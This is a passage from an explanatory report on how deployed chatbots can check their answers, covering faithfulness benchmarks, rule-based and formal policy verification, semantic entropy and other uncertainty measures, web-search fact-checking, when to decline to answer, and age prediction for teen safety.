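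The result, TRIVIA+, has 3,224 answers, of which 35% are unfaithful to their documents. The documents average 9,300 characters and the longest has 94,000, far more than in earlier benchmarks of this kind. Eighteen trained annotators labelled the answers sentence by sentence. In the first round, two people labelled each sentence, and if they disagreed, two or four more people labelled it. An answer counted as unfaithful if it contained at least one unfaithful sentence.

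Even trained people found this hard. A single annotator was right about 77% of the time, and when two agreed, they were right 89% of the time. Some of the final labels are presumably still wrong, so a perfect detector might not score 100%.

The researchers compared TRIVIA+ with RAGTruth's question-answering portion and with HaluEval, an older benchmark for which GPT-3.5 had deliberately written incorrect answers on instruction. They trained a detector, based on a model with 7 billion parameters, on each benchmark's own training answers. They also tested a plain judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a carefully written prompt and no training. These are the F1 scores:

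| | HaluEval (errors written to order) | RAGTruth (natural errors) | TRIVIA+ (natural errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained detector | 99.6% | 67.1% | 66.3% |
| Plain judge model | 82.5% | 61.7% | 69.4% |

The paper also gives the trained detector's range on natural errors as 66 to 69%, but the 69% is the judge's score.

Out of 100 TRIVIA+ answers, the judge would stop about 29 of the 35 faulty ones and 19 of the 65 sound ones. If only 10 in 100 were faulty and its error rates stayed the same, the judge would stop 8 faulty answers and 26 sound ones, so about three quarters of the answers it stopped would be sound.

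Every method did worse on longer documents. The judge's F1 fell from 71% on documents of under 1,000 characters to 62% on those of more than 5,000, and the trained detector's fell from 73% to 50%. A check that stopped every answer in TRIVIA+ would get an F1 of 52%, so the trained detector may have been close to useless on long documents.

Giving the judge three examples of its past mistakes did not help on TRIVIA+. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, from the AI company Vectara, reports that a larger pool of human-labelled examples substantially improved its judge, so the choice and number of examples may matter.

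Errors written on instruction are much easier to find than natural ones, partly because the instruction to write a wrong answer leaves traces in the text. When Chen and colleagues plotted the answers by their embeddings, HaluEval's errors formed a separate group, while the natural errors in RAGTruth and TRIVIA+ were mixed in with the sound answers. A detector trained on HaluEval can therefore learn to recognise deliberately wrong answers without learning to compare an answer with the document. It would have no such traces to detect in the shop's draft, where the model added "within five working days" without being told to make an error.

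HaluEval's documents are also short, typically about 320 characters, but length can't explain most of the gap, because the trained detector reached only 73% even on the shortest documents in TRIVIA+. Rathmayr and colleagues' probes, which were trained only on natural errors, had an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.94 on HaluEval's question-answering errors but only 0.64 to 0.70 on its summaries. So errors written on request aren't easy for every detector to catch, and training on answers produced in the same way probably contributed a lot to the 99.6%.

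Staged errors also tend to be obvious. Yu and colleagues created faulty examples by swapping the documents for ones that contradicted the answer, and their monitor scored an AUROC of 0.94. In a harder test, with questions that need facts from several documents, the monitor separated contradicted answers from faithful ones almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 for Llama 3 8B. It scored 0.855 for answers that the documents supported only in part, as is the case with the shop's three-claim draft.

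Newer models probably make better judges than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but much of the evidence also comes from tests with deliberately introduced errors. *SciTrue* (2026) combined several models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, to check scientific claims against tables and figures, and scored 96.2 out of 100 on 352 pairs of claims. Some of the false claims in that task were created by deliberate changes, such as swapping labels in a chart's legend.

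Companies can overestimate a model's accuracy in a similar way by using another language model to grade it. When Chen and colleagues replaced the human labels in TRIVIA+ with labels from a model, the three-example version of the judge appeared to reach an F1 of 93%, compared with 69% against the human labels.

### Matching numbers and names exactly

Simple code can check some claims without a language model. If a shirt cost £40 and the draft promises a refund of £25, a few lines of code can search the order record for £25 and find that it isn't there.

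Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* how their company, FlowX.AI, does this for data taken from business documents. The software first looks for the exact value and, if that fails, accepts a close match to allow for differences in formatting. It also looks for the value near an expected label such as "Amount Due", since the same number can mean something else elsewhere in the document. For example, if the customer lives at 25 High Street, an exact search would find 25 in the order record and wrongly count the £25 refund as supported. Other rules check the arithmetic, such as whether the items on an invoice add up to the total.

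The last kind of rule is essential for refunds because the correct amount, £20, doesn't appear in the order record either. The program has to halve the price and compare the result with the draft. Close matching is useful for names, since "Oxford shirt, blue" and "blue Oxford shirt" are the same product, but it needs care with numbers because it could match "30 days" to "80 days", which differ by only one character.

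Răduță and colleagues argue that such rules can catch errors a judge may miss, because the judge is also a language model and may find the same false statements plausible as the model that wrote them. That is a sensible reason to use both. But Răduță and colleagues sell the system, and the figures in their case study are illustrative, so the paper doesn't show how many errors the rules catch in practice. The rules also fail when the wording changes, like the earlier rule that missed "ninety days".

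### Proving that an answer follows from a policy

A more ambitious approach translates the whole policy into formal logic. Amazon sells such a service, called Automated Reasoning checks. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) explains how it works.

First, a language model turns the policy document into variables and rules. The shop's policy on disliked items might become

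$$31 \le \text{days} \le 60 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{refund} = 0.5 \times \text{price}$$

along with similar rules for the other periods. Staff can then inspect and correct the rules. When a draft arrives, language models translate it into a premise, here "days = 45", and a conclusion, "refund = 0.5 × price". A program called a solver searches for any values that satisfy the rules and the premise but not the conclusion. If no such values can exist, the conclusion follows and the service reports the answer as valid.

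A draft that promised this customer a full refund would be invalid, because it contradicts the rules. If the draft promised half the price and nobody had mentioned the order date, the result would be "satisfiable", meaning the answer could be right or wrong depending on the missing facts. The service then gives one example where the answer is right and one where it is wrong.

In the researchers' own example, a solver caught a chatbot's wrong answer that Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 had both accepted. A park charges $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and there is a 10% tax. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough in the low season, and the chatbot says no. The obvious calculation gives the same answer: $37.50 less 40% is $22.50, the fee makes it $32.50, and the tax brings it to $35.75. But visitors can also buy credit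 at 60 cents per dollar of admission and use it for part of the price, as long as they accept a discount of only 25%. The price before tax is then about $38.13, including the processing fee. Covering $15 of that with credit, which costs $9, brings the total to $32.13 before tax and $35.34 after it, so the senior has enough.

The weak point is the translation from ordinary language into logic, so the service has three language models translate each answer and by default requires all three to agree. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, by Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, proposes translating a statement into logic, back into English and into logic again, then testing whether the two logical versions are equivalent. In both designs, agreement is evidence of a faithful translation but not proof, because models can misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way each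 time.

### Does Amazon's 99% hold up?

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses from LLMs". AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeated the 99% figure.

The closest published support is a test by An and colleagues on 563 answers to questions about policy documents, each checked three times. They report 99.4% "soundness", which they define as

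$$\text{soundness} = 1 - \frac{\text{faulty answers approved}}{\text{all answers checked}}$$

A check that approved nothing would score 100% on soundness. The researchers acknowledge this and also report that the service approved 14.9% of valid answers. It sorted 42.4% of all answers correctly, which is accuracy in the ordinary sense. The advertised figure therefore appears to be soundness under another name, and it is badly misleading as a description of how well the service recognises correct answers.

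Converted into misses and false alarms, the results look like this:

| Check | Faulty answers stopped | Sound answers stopped | Share of approved answers that were faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations must agree | 98% | 85% | 5.6% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 95% | 72% | 7.8% |
| Judge model (Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking) | 91% | 45% | 7.3% |
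| MiniCheck | 65% | 16% | 17.0% |

The service let through the fewest faulty answers of these four, but its approval was only slightly more trustworthy than the judge's, and it stopped nearly twice as many sound answers. An and colleagues defend this tradeoff by arguing that a false promise in finance or healthcare is worse than a referral to a human. That may be true for a bank, but a shop would get little use from a chatbot if it had to send 85% of the correct refund answers to staff.

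The test used policy rules that no human had corrected. In a separate case study on Ryanair's refund policy, several hours of human correction raised the share of valid answers approved from 25% to 45.5%, and the service then approved none of 18 faulty ones. With so few cases, the true miss rate could still be as high as 15%. The work also exposed gaps in the policy, which offers a possible refund after a five-hour delay but does not make clear whether passengers who flew anyway qualify. No solver can settle that, but trying to write the rule down brings the ambiguity to someone's attention.

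The errors in the main test were also artificial. The researchers created them by removing conditions, negating claims and merging contradictory conditions, and they list this as a limitation. Given the trained detector's results on TRIVIA+, the figures for natural errors could be considerably worse.

A "valid" result can also miss problems in an answer. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who says that they can hand in homework late because they have a fake doctor's note. The service may call this valid if the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine. Similarly, the draft in the OpenAI tutorial that assumed an order within the last 30 days could pass because its conclusion follows from its premise, so another part of the system has to check the premise. The service only reports its findings, so the developer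 has to write the code that holds an answer back.

A statement can follow logically from its source and still mislead. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, argue that people routinely infer more from a sentence than strictly follows from it. Suppose the shop's assistant writes, "Some customers who return an item within 30 days get a full refund." This follows from a policy of refunding all such customers, but most readers would conclude that some of them don't get a full refund. Chan and colleagues suggest using language models to catch such cases, because the models tend to draw the same inferences as people.

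Another approach falls between using a solver and using a judge. In the usual method, which *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026) calls policy-as-prompt, a judge reads the whole policy and decides. Mazza and Levi (2026), in *SCOPE*, consider this unstable for policies with many clauses. Their system converts the policy into narrow questions, which small models answer, and ordinary code, which does the counting and combines the answers. For the shop, a model might answer "Does this text promise a refund?", while code extracts the number of days and applies the right rule. Another model repeatedly generates cases where the program might depart from the policy, and the system revises the program to fix them. On four policy tasks, the system had the highest average accuracy of the methods they compared, and its verdicts varied much less between runs than those of large reasoning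 models. It offers no proof, but it can handle questions that nobody could write as a formula, such as whether a reply was rude.

### Grounded answers that are false

All of these methods test whether an answer agrees with a source or a rule. Current models often make claims that the documents they are given don't support. In December 2025, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) ranked Google's Gemini 3 Pro first overall, with a score of 69.0% on the grounding part. The other 31% of its answers were not necessarily false, because the benchmark's original rules also fail answers that don't address the request, and a claim can be correct even if the document doesn't support it.

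*DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 got higher official scores than a system designed to stay close to the sources when answering scientific questions from supplied documents, some of them irrelevant. But their faithfulness scores were far below the more cautious system's 0.784, because they had answered mostly from what they learned in training. A grounding check would have stopped many of the answers that earned high official scores. Whether that is a fault depends on the product. A student might be better off with the model's general knowledge, but a shop's customer needs an answer based on that shop's rules.

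The opposite error, passing a false answer, is more dangerous because the check doesn't reveal it. If 2% of the shop's pages are out of date and customers ask about all pages equally often, even a perfect grounding check will pass a false answer about one time in fifty. When retrieval fetches the wrong page, such as the standard refund policy for an item bought in a clearance sale, the judge checks the answer against the same irrelevant text the model used, so a wrong answer can pass. A formal proof has the same limit, since it starts from rules that someone extracted from a document.

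Even the simplest claim in the refund example, "The customer ordered the shirt 45 days ago", has this problem. It is grounded because the customer said so. If the order was really 62 days old, the policy allows no refund, but a promise to refund half the price could still pass every check described so far. The shop has to look up the order to catch the mistake.

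## How can an answer be checked when there is no source to compare it with?

Suppose the customer with the shirt asks what year its brand was founded. The shop's documents don't cover this, so the model answers from what it learned in training, and a grounding check would block the answer whether it was right or wrong. The shop can instead measure how uncertain the model is, or look for a source when it checks the answer, usually by searching the web.

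### Asking the same question ten times

A model that has learned a fact well tends to give the same answer every time, while a model that is guessing tends to give different ones. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a score that later studies routinely use for comparison. The check has three steps:

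1. Put the question to the model several times, typically ten, at a temperature high enough for the answers to vary.
2. Group the answers that mean the same. A second model compares each new answer with one answer from every existing group, and adds it to a group only if each of the two entails the other. An answer that fits no group starts a new one.
3. Work out the share of answers in each group, $p_j$, and compute the entropy of these shares:

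$$SE = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j$$

If all ten answers give 1987, in whatever words, there is one group with a share of 1 and the entropy is 0. If five say 1987, three say 1978 and two say 1990, the entropy is

$$-(0.5\log_2 0.5 + 0.3\log_2 0.3 + 0.2\log_2 0.2) \approx 1.49$$

Ten different years would give the maximum, 3.32. A shop with a threshold of 1 would send the answer in the first case and hold it back in the other two.

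Without the grouping, "1987" and "It started in 1987" would count as a disagreement. But the grouping can go wrong. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, a model sometimes gave the launch date of a television service as 1998 and sometimes as 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the method put the two answers in different groups and wrongly treated the model as uncertain.

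This version counts answers. *OpenHalDet* (2026) describes another version, which weights each answer by the probability the model gave it. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two performed about equally well. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 for picking out wrong answers, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that ignored meaning and 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true.

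For a longer text, the check first splits the answer into claims. A language model writes questions that each claim would answer, and the original model answers each question three more times. Regenerating the whole text would work less well because the new version might cover different facts. For example, if one biography covered a person's career and the next covered their family, the difference would not show whether either was true.

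SelfCheckGPT, which is a year older, also compares samples, but it scores each sentence of the draft instead of the question. In the version that uses an entailment model, the score is the share of samples that contradict the sentence. With the same ten samples, a draft that gives 1987 conflicts with five and scores 0.5, while a draft that gives 1990 conflicts with eight and scores 0.8. The semantic entropy is 1.49 for both drafts. *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) tested several versions on 238 passages by GPT-3, mostly about individual people. The best version prompted a language model to make the comparisons, but needed a lot of computing.

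### Reading the model's probabilities and hidden states

Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much text generation as generating one, and if all ten differ, comparing them can take up to 90 entailment judgements, two for each pair. A check that needs less computation uses the probabilities the model computed while writing the draft. At each step, the entropy of the next-token probabilities is low if one token has most of the probability and high if many tokens are plausible.

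Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, combine the average token entropy of an answer, $\bar h$, with its highest, $h_{\max}$:

$$\text{score} = \sqrt{F(\bar h)\cdot F(h_{\max})}$$

$F(x)$ is the share of tokens with entropy at most $x$ in a reference set of mostly sound answers. If the draft's average entropy is higher than that of 70% of those tokens and its peak is higher than that of 98%, the score is $\sqrt{0.70 \cdot 0.98}$, or 0.83. Including the peak makes sense because the year may be the only uncertain token in a sentence.

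The researchers tested ten models on eight sets of questions and found that this single-pass score performed statistically indistinguishably from semantic entropy and most of the other leading methods. For GPT-4o-mini, its AUROC averaged 0.68 over the eight sets, against 0.58 for semantic entropy. These figures may slightly overstate the method's performance, because the researchers built the reference set from the same answers they tested. The method is also weak on answers of fewer than ten tokens, such as "1987".

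Some providers don't reveal token probabilities. A company can then run the finished text through an open model and use that model's probabilities instead. But Pesaranghader and Li (2026) point out in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* that this measures the uncertainty of the second model, which may have learned different things.

A company that runs its own model can also train a probe on the model's hidden states. It collects those states on questions with known answers and fits a formula that predicts whether the model answered each one correctly. The observer probes in the previous section instead read a second model that had the documents. Farquhar and colleagues' version had an average AUROC of 0.687, and did worse when the training questions came from a different set than the test questions. Villani and colleagues' results for a similar probe on Llama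 3 8B ranged from 0.56 on one set of maths problems to 0.86 on trivia. A shop would therefore need marked answers to its own customers' questions before it could trust a probe.

### Does the ranking of these methods hold on small models?

The original papers ranked semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT above methods based on token probabilities. Mittal and Mittal (2026), in *Does the Ranking Hold?*, tested this on models small enough for a phone or laptop. They compressed two models of 3 billion parameters, asked each 200 trivia questions without any documents, and drew five extra samples per question. These are the AUROCs:

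| Detector | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap between the answer and the samples | 0.836 | 0.873 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment version | 0.723 | 0.856 |
| Token probabilities | 0.718 | 0.887 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.691 | 0.892 |

Semantic entropy ranked last on one model and first on the other. The rank correlation between the two models' results is −0.80, and Mittal and Mittal conclude that the ranking "actively inverts".

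The data are too thin for that. The models answered only 6.0% and 2.5% of the questions correctly, so each AUROC rests on 12 or 5 correct answers, and the confidence intervals overlap heavily. If four detectors were ordered at random, a correlation of −0.80 or lower would occur one time in six. The audit does show that nobody has established a ranking for such models, and that simple word overlap, which still needs the extra samples but not the entailment model, may do as well as the elaborate methods on short answers.

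Mittal and Mittal also found that the standard automatic marker was unreliable on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. It passed about 60% of the answers, although published accuracy for models of this size is below 30%. Judged against these marks, all four detectors scored close to chance.

*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compared six detectors on 600 answers from four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The best detector, which asked the model to evaluate its own answer, had an AUROC of 0.688. Semantic entropy, a judge model and a check against retrieved text tended to score correct answers worse than wrong ones. An engineer who copied a detector and its threshold from a paper about larger models could therefore block correct answers more often than wrong ones.

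### When the model is wrong every time

If all ten samples give 1987, semantic entropy is 0 whether or not 1987 is right. Farquhar and colleagues designed the measure for errors that change from sample to sample, and warned in 2024 that it does not help with errors a model has learned from faulty training data.

Studies in 2026 found that repeated errors are common, but their estimates differ depending on whether they count identical wording or identical meaning. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, Li, Dai and Li (2026) found that about 12% of Llama 3 8B's wrong answers on one question set were worded identically in all ten samples. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) found identical meaning in 39% of the hallucinated cases on a set of ambiguous questions and in 99% on financial summaries. Token probabilities often still gave some warning in these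 cases, but not when the model also gave its tokens high probabilities.

*The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) used a looser definition, counting an error as repeated if it appeared in at least two of three samples. By this count, repeated errors made up 16 to 77% of hallucinations, depending on the model and the questions. For example, one model was asked three times which sport Masahito Noto plays and answered baseball each time, but he plays football.

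Disagreement between samples separated the varying errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96. For repeated errors, the AUROC was only 0.34 to 0.55, which is no better than guessing and sometimes worse. Darshan and colleagues warn that this comparison is partly circular, because they sorted the errors by agreement and then tested a detector that measures agreement. When they instead measured how much the full responses differed in wording or meaning, repeated errors were still harder to detect in all 12 combinations of model and question set, though by a smaller margin of 0.08 to 0.29.

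The training that turns a raw language model into an assistant seems to make the problem worse. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, asked five models about 22,000 factual questions before and after this training. They counted confident errors, meaning wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 95%. Each model made 38 to 104 of these errors before the training and 560 to 2,061 after it. When the researchers drew ten new samples for each confident error, 68.4% of the errors recurred with the same false name or fact.

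Semantic entropy is probably more useful for assistants than Huang and colleagues' results suggest. They report that its AUROC fell from 0.78 on the raw models to 0.51, close to chance, on the trained ones. Li and colleagues measured 0.66 to 0.78 on three other trained models, and Farquhar and colleagues' original 0.790 also came from trained models. Huang and colleagues' figure may be lower because they concentrated their repeated sampling on confident errors, which are the hardest kind for this method to detect.

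### Do consistency checks miss errors that follow from other errors?

In a long answer, a model can also become confident about something false because of what it has already written. Once it has wrongly written that the brand started in Milan in 1987, it has to continue from that text, and a sentence about the founder's Milanese workshop becomes a natural next step. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, tested whether semantic entropy gives less warning of such follow-on errors.

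Four Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, wrote long answers to open-ended questions on 401 topics. A Claude model with web search split the answers into claims and labelled each one as supported or unsupported. Chakrabarti then compared the semantic entropy of the first unsupported claim with that of the unsupported claims that came directly after it:

| Model | First errors | Their average entropy | Follow-on errors | Their average entropy |
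|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 763 | 0.365 | 4,588 | 0.264 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 737 | 0.296 | 2,754 | 0.204 |
| Qwen3 4B | 708 | 0.306 | 2,110 | 0.203 |
| Qwen3 8B | 650 | 0.255 | 1,448 | 0.167 |

Overall, there were nearly four times as many follow-on errors as first errors, and their entropy was 28 to 34% lower. The entropy figures use natural logarithms, so the 5-3-2 split would score 1.03 and a 9-1 split 0.33. Even the first errors therefore produced little disagreement on average.

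Chakrabarti calls semantic entropy "blind" to the follow-on errors, which is stronger than these numbers justify. The lower average doesn't show how many errors a check would miss, because that also depends on the check's threshold and on the scores of sound claims. Chakrabarti leaves a direct comparison of detectors for later work. The labels could also be wrong, since no human had checked a sample of them.

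The study gives good evidence that errors cluster. In answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, the 8-billion-parameter model's next claim was unsupported 50% of the time after an unsupported claim and 29% after a supported one. The ratio between these rates was higher for larger models, although they made fewer errors overall. After finding one false claim in a long answer, it would therefore be sensible to check the next few more strictly, even if the model's confidence in them appears high.

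### Can anything make repeated errors visible?

Rewording the question sometimes works. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes errors that disappear when someone asks the same thing in other words from errors that recur whatever the wording. Sampling one exact question ten times could miss both kinds, while sampling ten paraphrases should catch the first. (Confusingly, this paper uses "confabulation" for the recurring errors, whereas Farquhar and colleagues use it for the arbitrary ones.)

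Developers can also change the model. Li and colleagues trained models on several wordings of each correct answer, which made the models' wrong answers vary more in meaning. For Llama 3 8B, the AUROC of semantic entropy on trivia rose from 0.778 to as much as 0.816. For Qwen2.5 7B, it rose from 0.732 to as much as 0.839, but ordinary fine-tuning alone raised it to 0.803.

Huang and colleagues limited how much training could increase a model's preference for one answer over another, which reduced confident errors by up to 35.3% compared with the standard procedure. They also tested five remedies that leave the model unchanged, including cautionary prompts, asking it to correct itself and comparing samples. None of the five removed more than about 8% of the confident errors while preserving at least 97% of the correct answers.

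### Searching the web for each claim

If a model repeats the same error in every sample, comparing the samples won't reveal it, but an outside source can. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) matches detectors to types of error, and recommends external evidence for wrong beliefs that a model holds confidently. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) compared detection with and without a source on a difficult set of questions about scientists. Uncertainty methods had an AUROC of 0.528 to 0.580 and probes had 0.569 to 0.657, while a checker with complete and correct profiles of the scientists reached 0.987. The comparison is unfair because the profiles contained the answers, but it shows that the errors were easy to recognise with the right document.

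A web-based check tries to find a source to compare the answer with. Chakrabarti's verifier, for example, extracts the claims from an answer, writes search queries for each one, reads the results and decides whether they support the claim. Once a source has been found, the work is the same as checking a claim against a supplied source.

The work grows with the number of claims. At one search per claim, an answer with thirty claims needs thirty searches, and a model has to read the results of each. The customer waits for all of this unless the searches run at the same time.

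The verdict also depends on the quality of the pages the search finds. If the shirt's brand is obscure, the check may find no support online for a true founding year and wrongly flag it. If the search finds another company with the same name, the check may reject a true year or approve a false one. Popular misconceptions are especially hard to catch, because a model may have learned them from the same web pages that the search returns as evidence. Sometimes the results don't settle the question. Chakrabarti dropped such claims from the analysis, but a shop has to decide whether to send them.

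A system can save money by searching only when the model seems unsure. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes one that uses entropy to decide when to search. Wrong answers generally had higher entropy than right ones, but when the model was highly confident in a misconception, such as a popular misquotation, entropy was low and the system skipped the search. Part of the saving therefore comes from skipping searches for the errors that most need checking. A shop could reduce this risk by always searching for certain kinds of claim, such as anything about safety, however confident the model is.

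### When should the system decline to answer?

All these methods produce a score, and the shop has to decide at what score the assistant should say that it doesn't know. The penalty rule for tests, under which a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right, also works for a shop. If a right answer is worth $G$ and a wrong one costs $L$, the cut-off is

$$\frac{L}{G+L}$$

If a wrong founding year does as much harm as a right one does good, the assistant should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. If a customer with a wool allergy asks what a shirt contains, a wrong answer might do 99 times as much harm as a right one does good, so the assistant should answer only when it is more than 99% likely to be right.

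This rule uses the true chance, which can be far from the model's own probabilities. Huang and colleagues measured the average gap between the probability Llama 3.1 8B assigned to its answers and the share that were correct. The gap was about 2 percentage points for the raw model and 26 for the trained one. The shop should therefore mark a sample of past answers by hand, calculate the share that were correct at each score, and use those results to set the threshold.

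Huang and colleagues' counts also show how declining changes the error rate. This table compares answering everything with answering only when the average token probability is at least 95%:

| Model | Wrong if it answers everything | Share of questions it answers at the threshold | Wrong among those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, raw | 44.7% | 6.5% | 2.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained as an assistant | 54.4% | 25.1% | 10.7% |
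| Qwen3 8B, raw | 54.1% | 8.7% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, trained as an assistant | 62.1% | 31.1% | 25.6% |

Declining to answer cut the Llama assistant's error rate from 54.4% to 10.7%, but the assistant left three quarters of the questions unanswered, including 5,157 that it would have got right. The Qwen assistant was still wrong in a quarter of the answers it gave. The assistants answer far more questions at this threshold than the raw models do. A higher threshold might bring them closer to the raw models, but they would also decline more often.

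A stricter semantic entropy threshold can reduce errors only up to a point. Suppose the assistant gets 70 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong, and all ten samples agree on 50 of the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones. The strictest rule is to decline whenever any two samples disagree. The assistant then answers 62 questions and gets 12 wrong, which is 19%. Reducing the error rate further would take a different kind of check, such as a web search.

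A model can also learn to predict whether it can answer a question before it writes an answer. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, had models attempt each training question five times, then rewarded them for predicting whether they could solve it or should hand it to a stronger system. On maths problems, Qwen3 4B averaged an F1 score of 0.80 across the two decisions, compared with 0.78 for comparing five complete answers and 0.75 for semantic entropy. The gain is small, but the model needed only about 151 tokens to decide, without writing five solutions first. On science questions, the model scored 0.64.

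Models trained with rewards kept all of their original performance in maths, while models fine-tuned to output only the decision kept about a third of it on average.

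## How does a system judge whether an answer suits the user's age and situation?

A suitability check first estimates who the user is, then tests the draft against the policy for that kind of user. The 13-year-old with the shirt will see the invitation to open a store credit account if the shop mistakes the child for an adult, or if it has the right age but the check misses the invitation.

These errors compound. Suppose the shop recognises 90% of its customers under 18, and its check stops 80% of the unsuitable answers written for the ones it recognises. Out of 100 unsuitable answers to minors, the check tests 90 against the right policy and stops 72, so 28 of the 100 reach a child.

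### Estimating who the user is

A service can ask for a date of birth, predict age from behaviour, request proof of identity, or let a parent link their account to their child's. ChatGPT uses all four to some degree. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. The model uses the stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day it is active and patterns of use. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics a user talks about.

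When the age prediction is uncertain, the account gets the safer version. An adult given that version by mistake can prove their age to Persona, an outside company, with a live selfie or a government ID. A parent whose account is linked to a teenager's can manage some settings, but the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time.

Young children often talk to a chatbot instead of typing, so a system may have to estimate age from a voice. Stewart, Kraus and Casal (2026), in *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, gave recordings of children under 13 to three models that accept audio. The models judged the child to be over 13 in 2.5% to 42.5% of responses, and every model sometimes placed the same recording both under 13 and over 18. In one case, a software library had silently encoded the audio twice, and the model then judged children aged 5 to 10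 to be in their thirties and forties and invented explanations. Testing the model alone would have missed this error because the library caused it.

### What do the errors of age prediction add up to?

Suppose a service has a million users, of whom 8% are minors. Its age prediction recognises 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults:

| | Treated as a minor | Treated as an adult | Total |
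|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 72,000 | 8,000 | 80,000 |
| Adults | 46,000 | 874,000 | 920,000 |
| Total | 118,000 | 882,000 | 1,000,000 |

The system misses 8,000 minors and restricts 46,000 adults. Its precision is 61%, so nearly four in ten people in the teen version are adults. If the company lowers the threshold until the system recognises 95% of minors, the false alarm rate might rise to 12%. The system would then miss 4,000 minors and restrict 110,400 adults, about 16 more adults for each additional minor it protects.

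The real miss rate may be similar. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI's system had mistaken minors for adults in roughly 12% of cases, and that ChatGPT had about 100 million underage users a week. If that rate held for all of them, 12 million minors would have been given the adult version.

An independent test found a more basic failure. For Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and wrote about 1,000 prompts over seven days as young adolescents would. They mentioned locker combinations, middle-school homework and starting puberty, and eventually said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies but never switched an account to the teen version. Seven days may be too short for a system that learns from patterns of use. It is harder to explain why stating their age had no effect on the account,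 since the model had evidently processed it.

### Privacy, adults' access and protection

Those 46,000 adults can get the full service back only by submitting a selfie or an identity document. OpenAI says that Persona deletes the selfie or ID within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an age prediction. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported complaints from adults stuck in the teen version who considered this check an invasion of privacy.

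Common Sense Media instead recommends treating everyone as a minor until they prove otherwise. In the example above, this would protect the 80,000 minors, except the few who got past the identity check. It would also put 920,000 adults in the teen version until they verified their age. Tech Policy Press' *Teen safety is the price of admission for OpenAI and its peers* raises the questions of what accuracy is good enough and how someone can contest a wrong classification.

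How much an adult loses by being treated as a teenager depends on what the teen version removes. An adult who can't use violent role play until they upload a selfie to verify their age loses little, but one who wants frank information about an eating disorder may lose more and be less willing to identify themselves.

Some services can avoid the dispute. If the shop's assistant never invites anyone to open a credit account by chat, the shop doesn't need to know which users are 13.

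### One answer, four readers

Suppose someone asks a general chatbot how to lose weight before the summer, and the draft reads: "Eat about 500 calories a day less than you burn, skip snacks, and weigh yourself once a week." A reasonable policy might judge it like this:

| Reader | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | Pass | This is ordinary diet advice. |
| Adult who mentioned recovering from anorexia | Stop | A calorie target and regular weighing could encourage a relapse. |
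| 15-year-old | Stop | The draft assumes that someone who is still growing needs to lose weight. A better answer would cover regular meals and exercise, and suggest seeing a doctor before cutting calories. |
| 9-year-old | Stop | A child shouldn't diet alone and may not understand calories. A better answer would be short, say that bodies change as they grow, and suggest talking to a parent or doctor. |

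The 15-year-old is the hardest case. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* says answers should neither condescend to teenagers nor treat them as adults, and a flat refusal would probably be condescending. KORA, which measures how safe AI systems are for children, uses age bands of 7 to 9, 10 to 12 and 13 to 17. It describes the youngest group as concrete thinkers who place high trust in authority, and the oldest as more independent but exposed to social pressure and emotional intensity.

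Products often distinguish fewer age groups. ChatGPT's terms require users to be at least 13, so it has no version for 9-year-olds. Common Sense Media found no detectable difference between answers given to accounts registered to 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds.

### Classifiers with fixed categories

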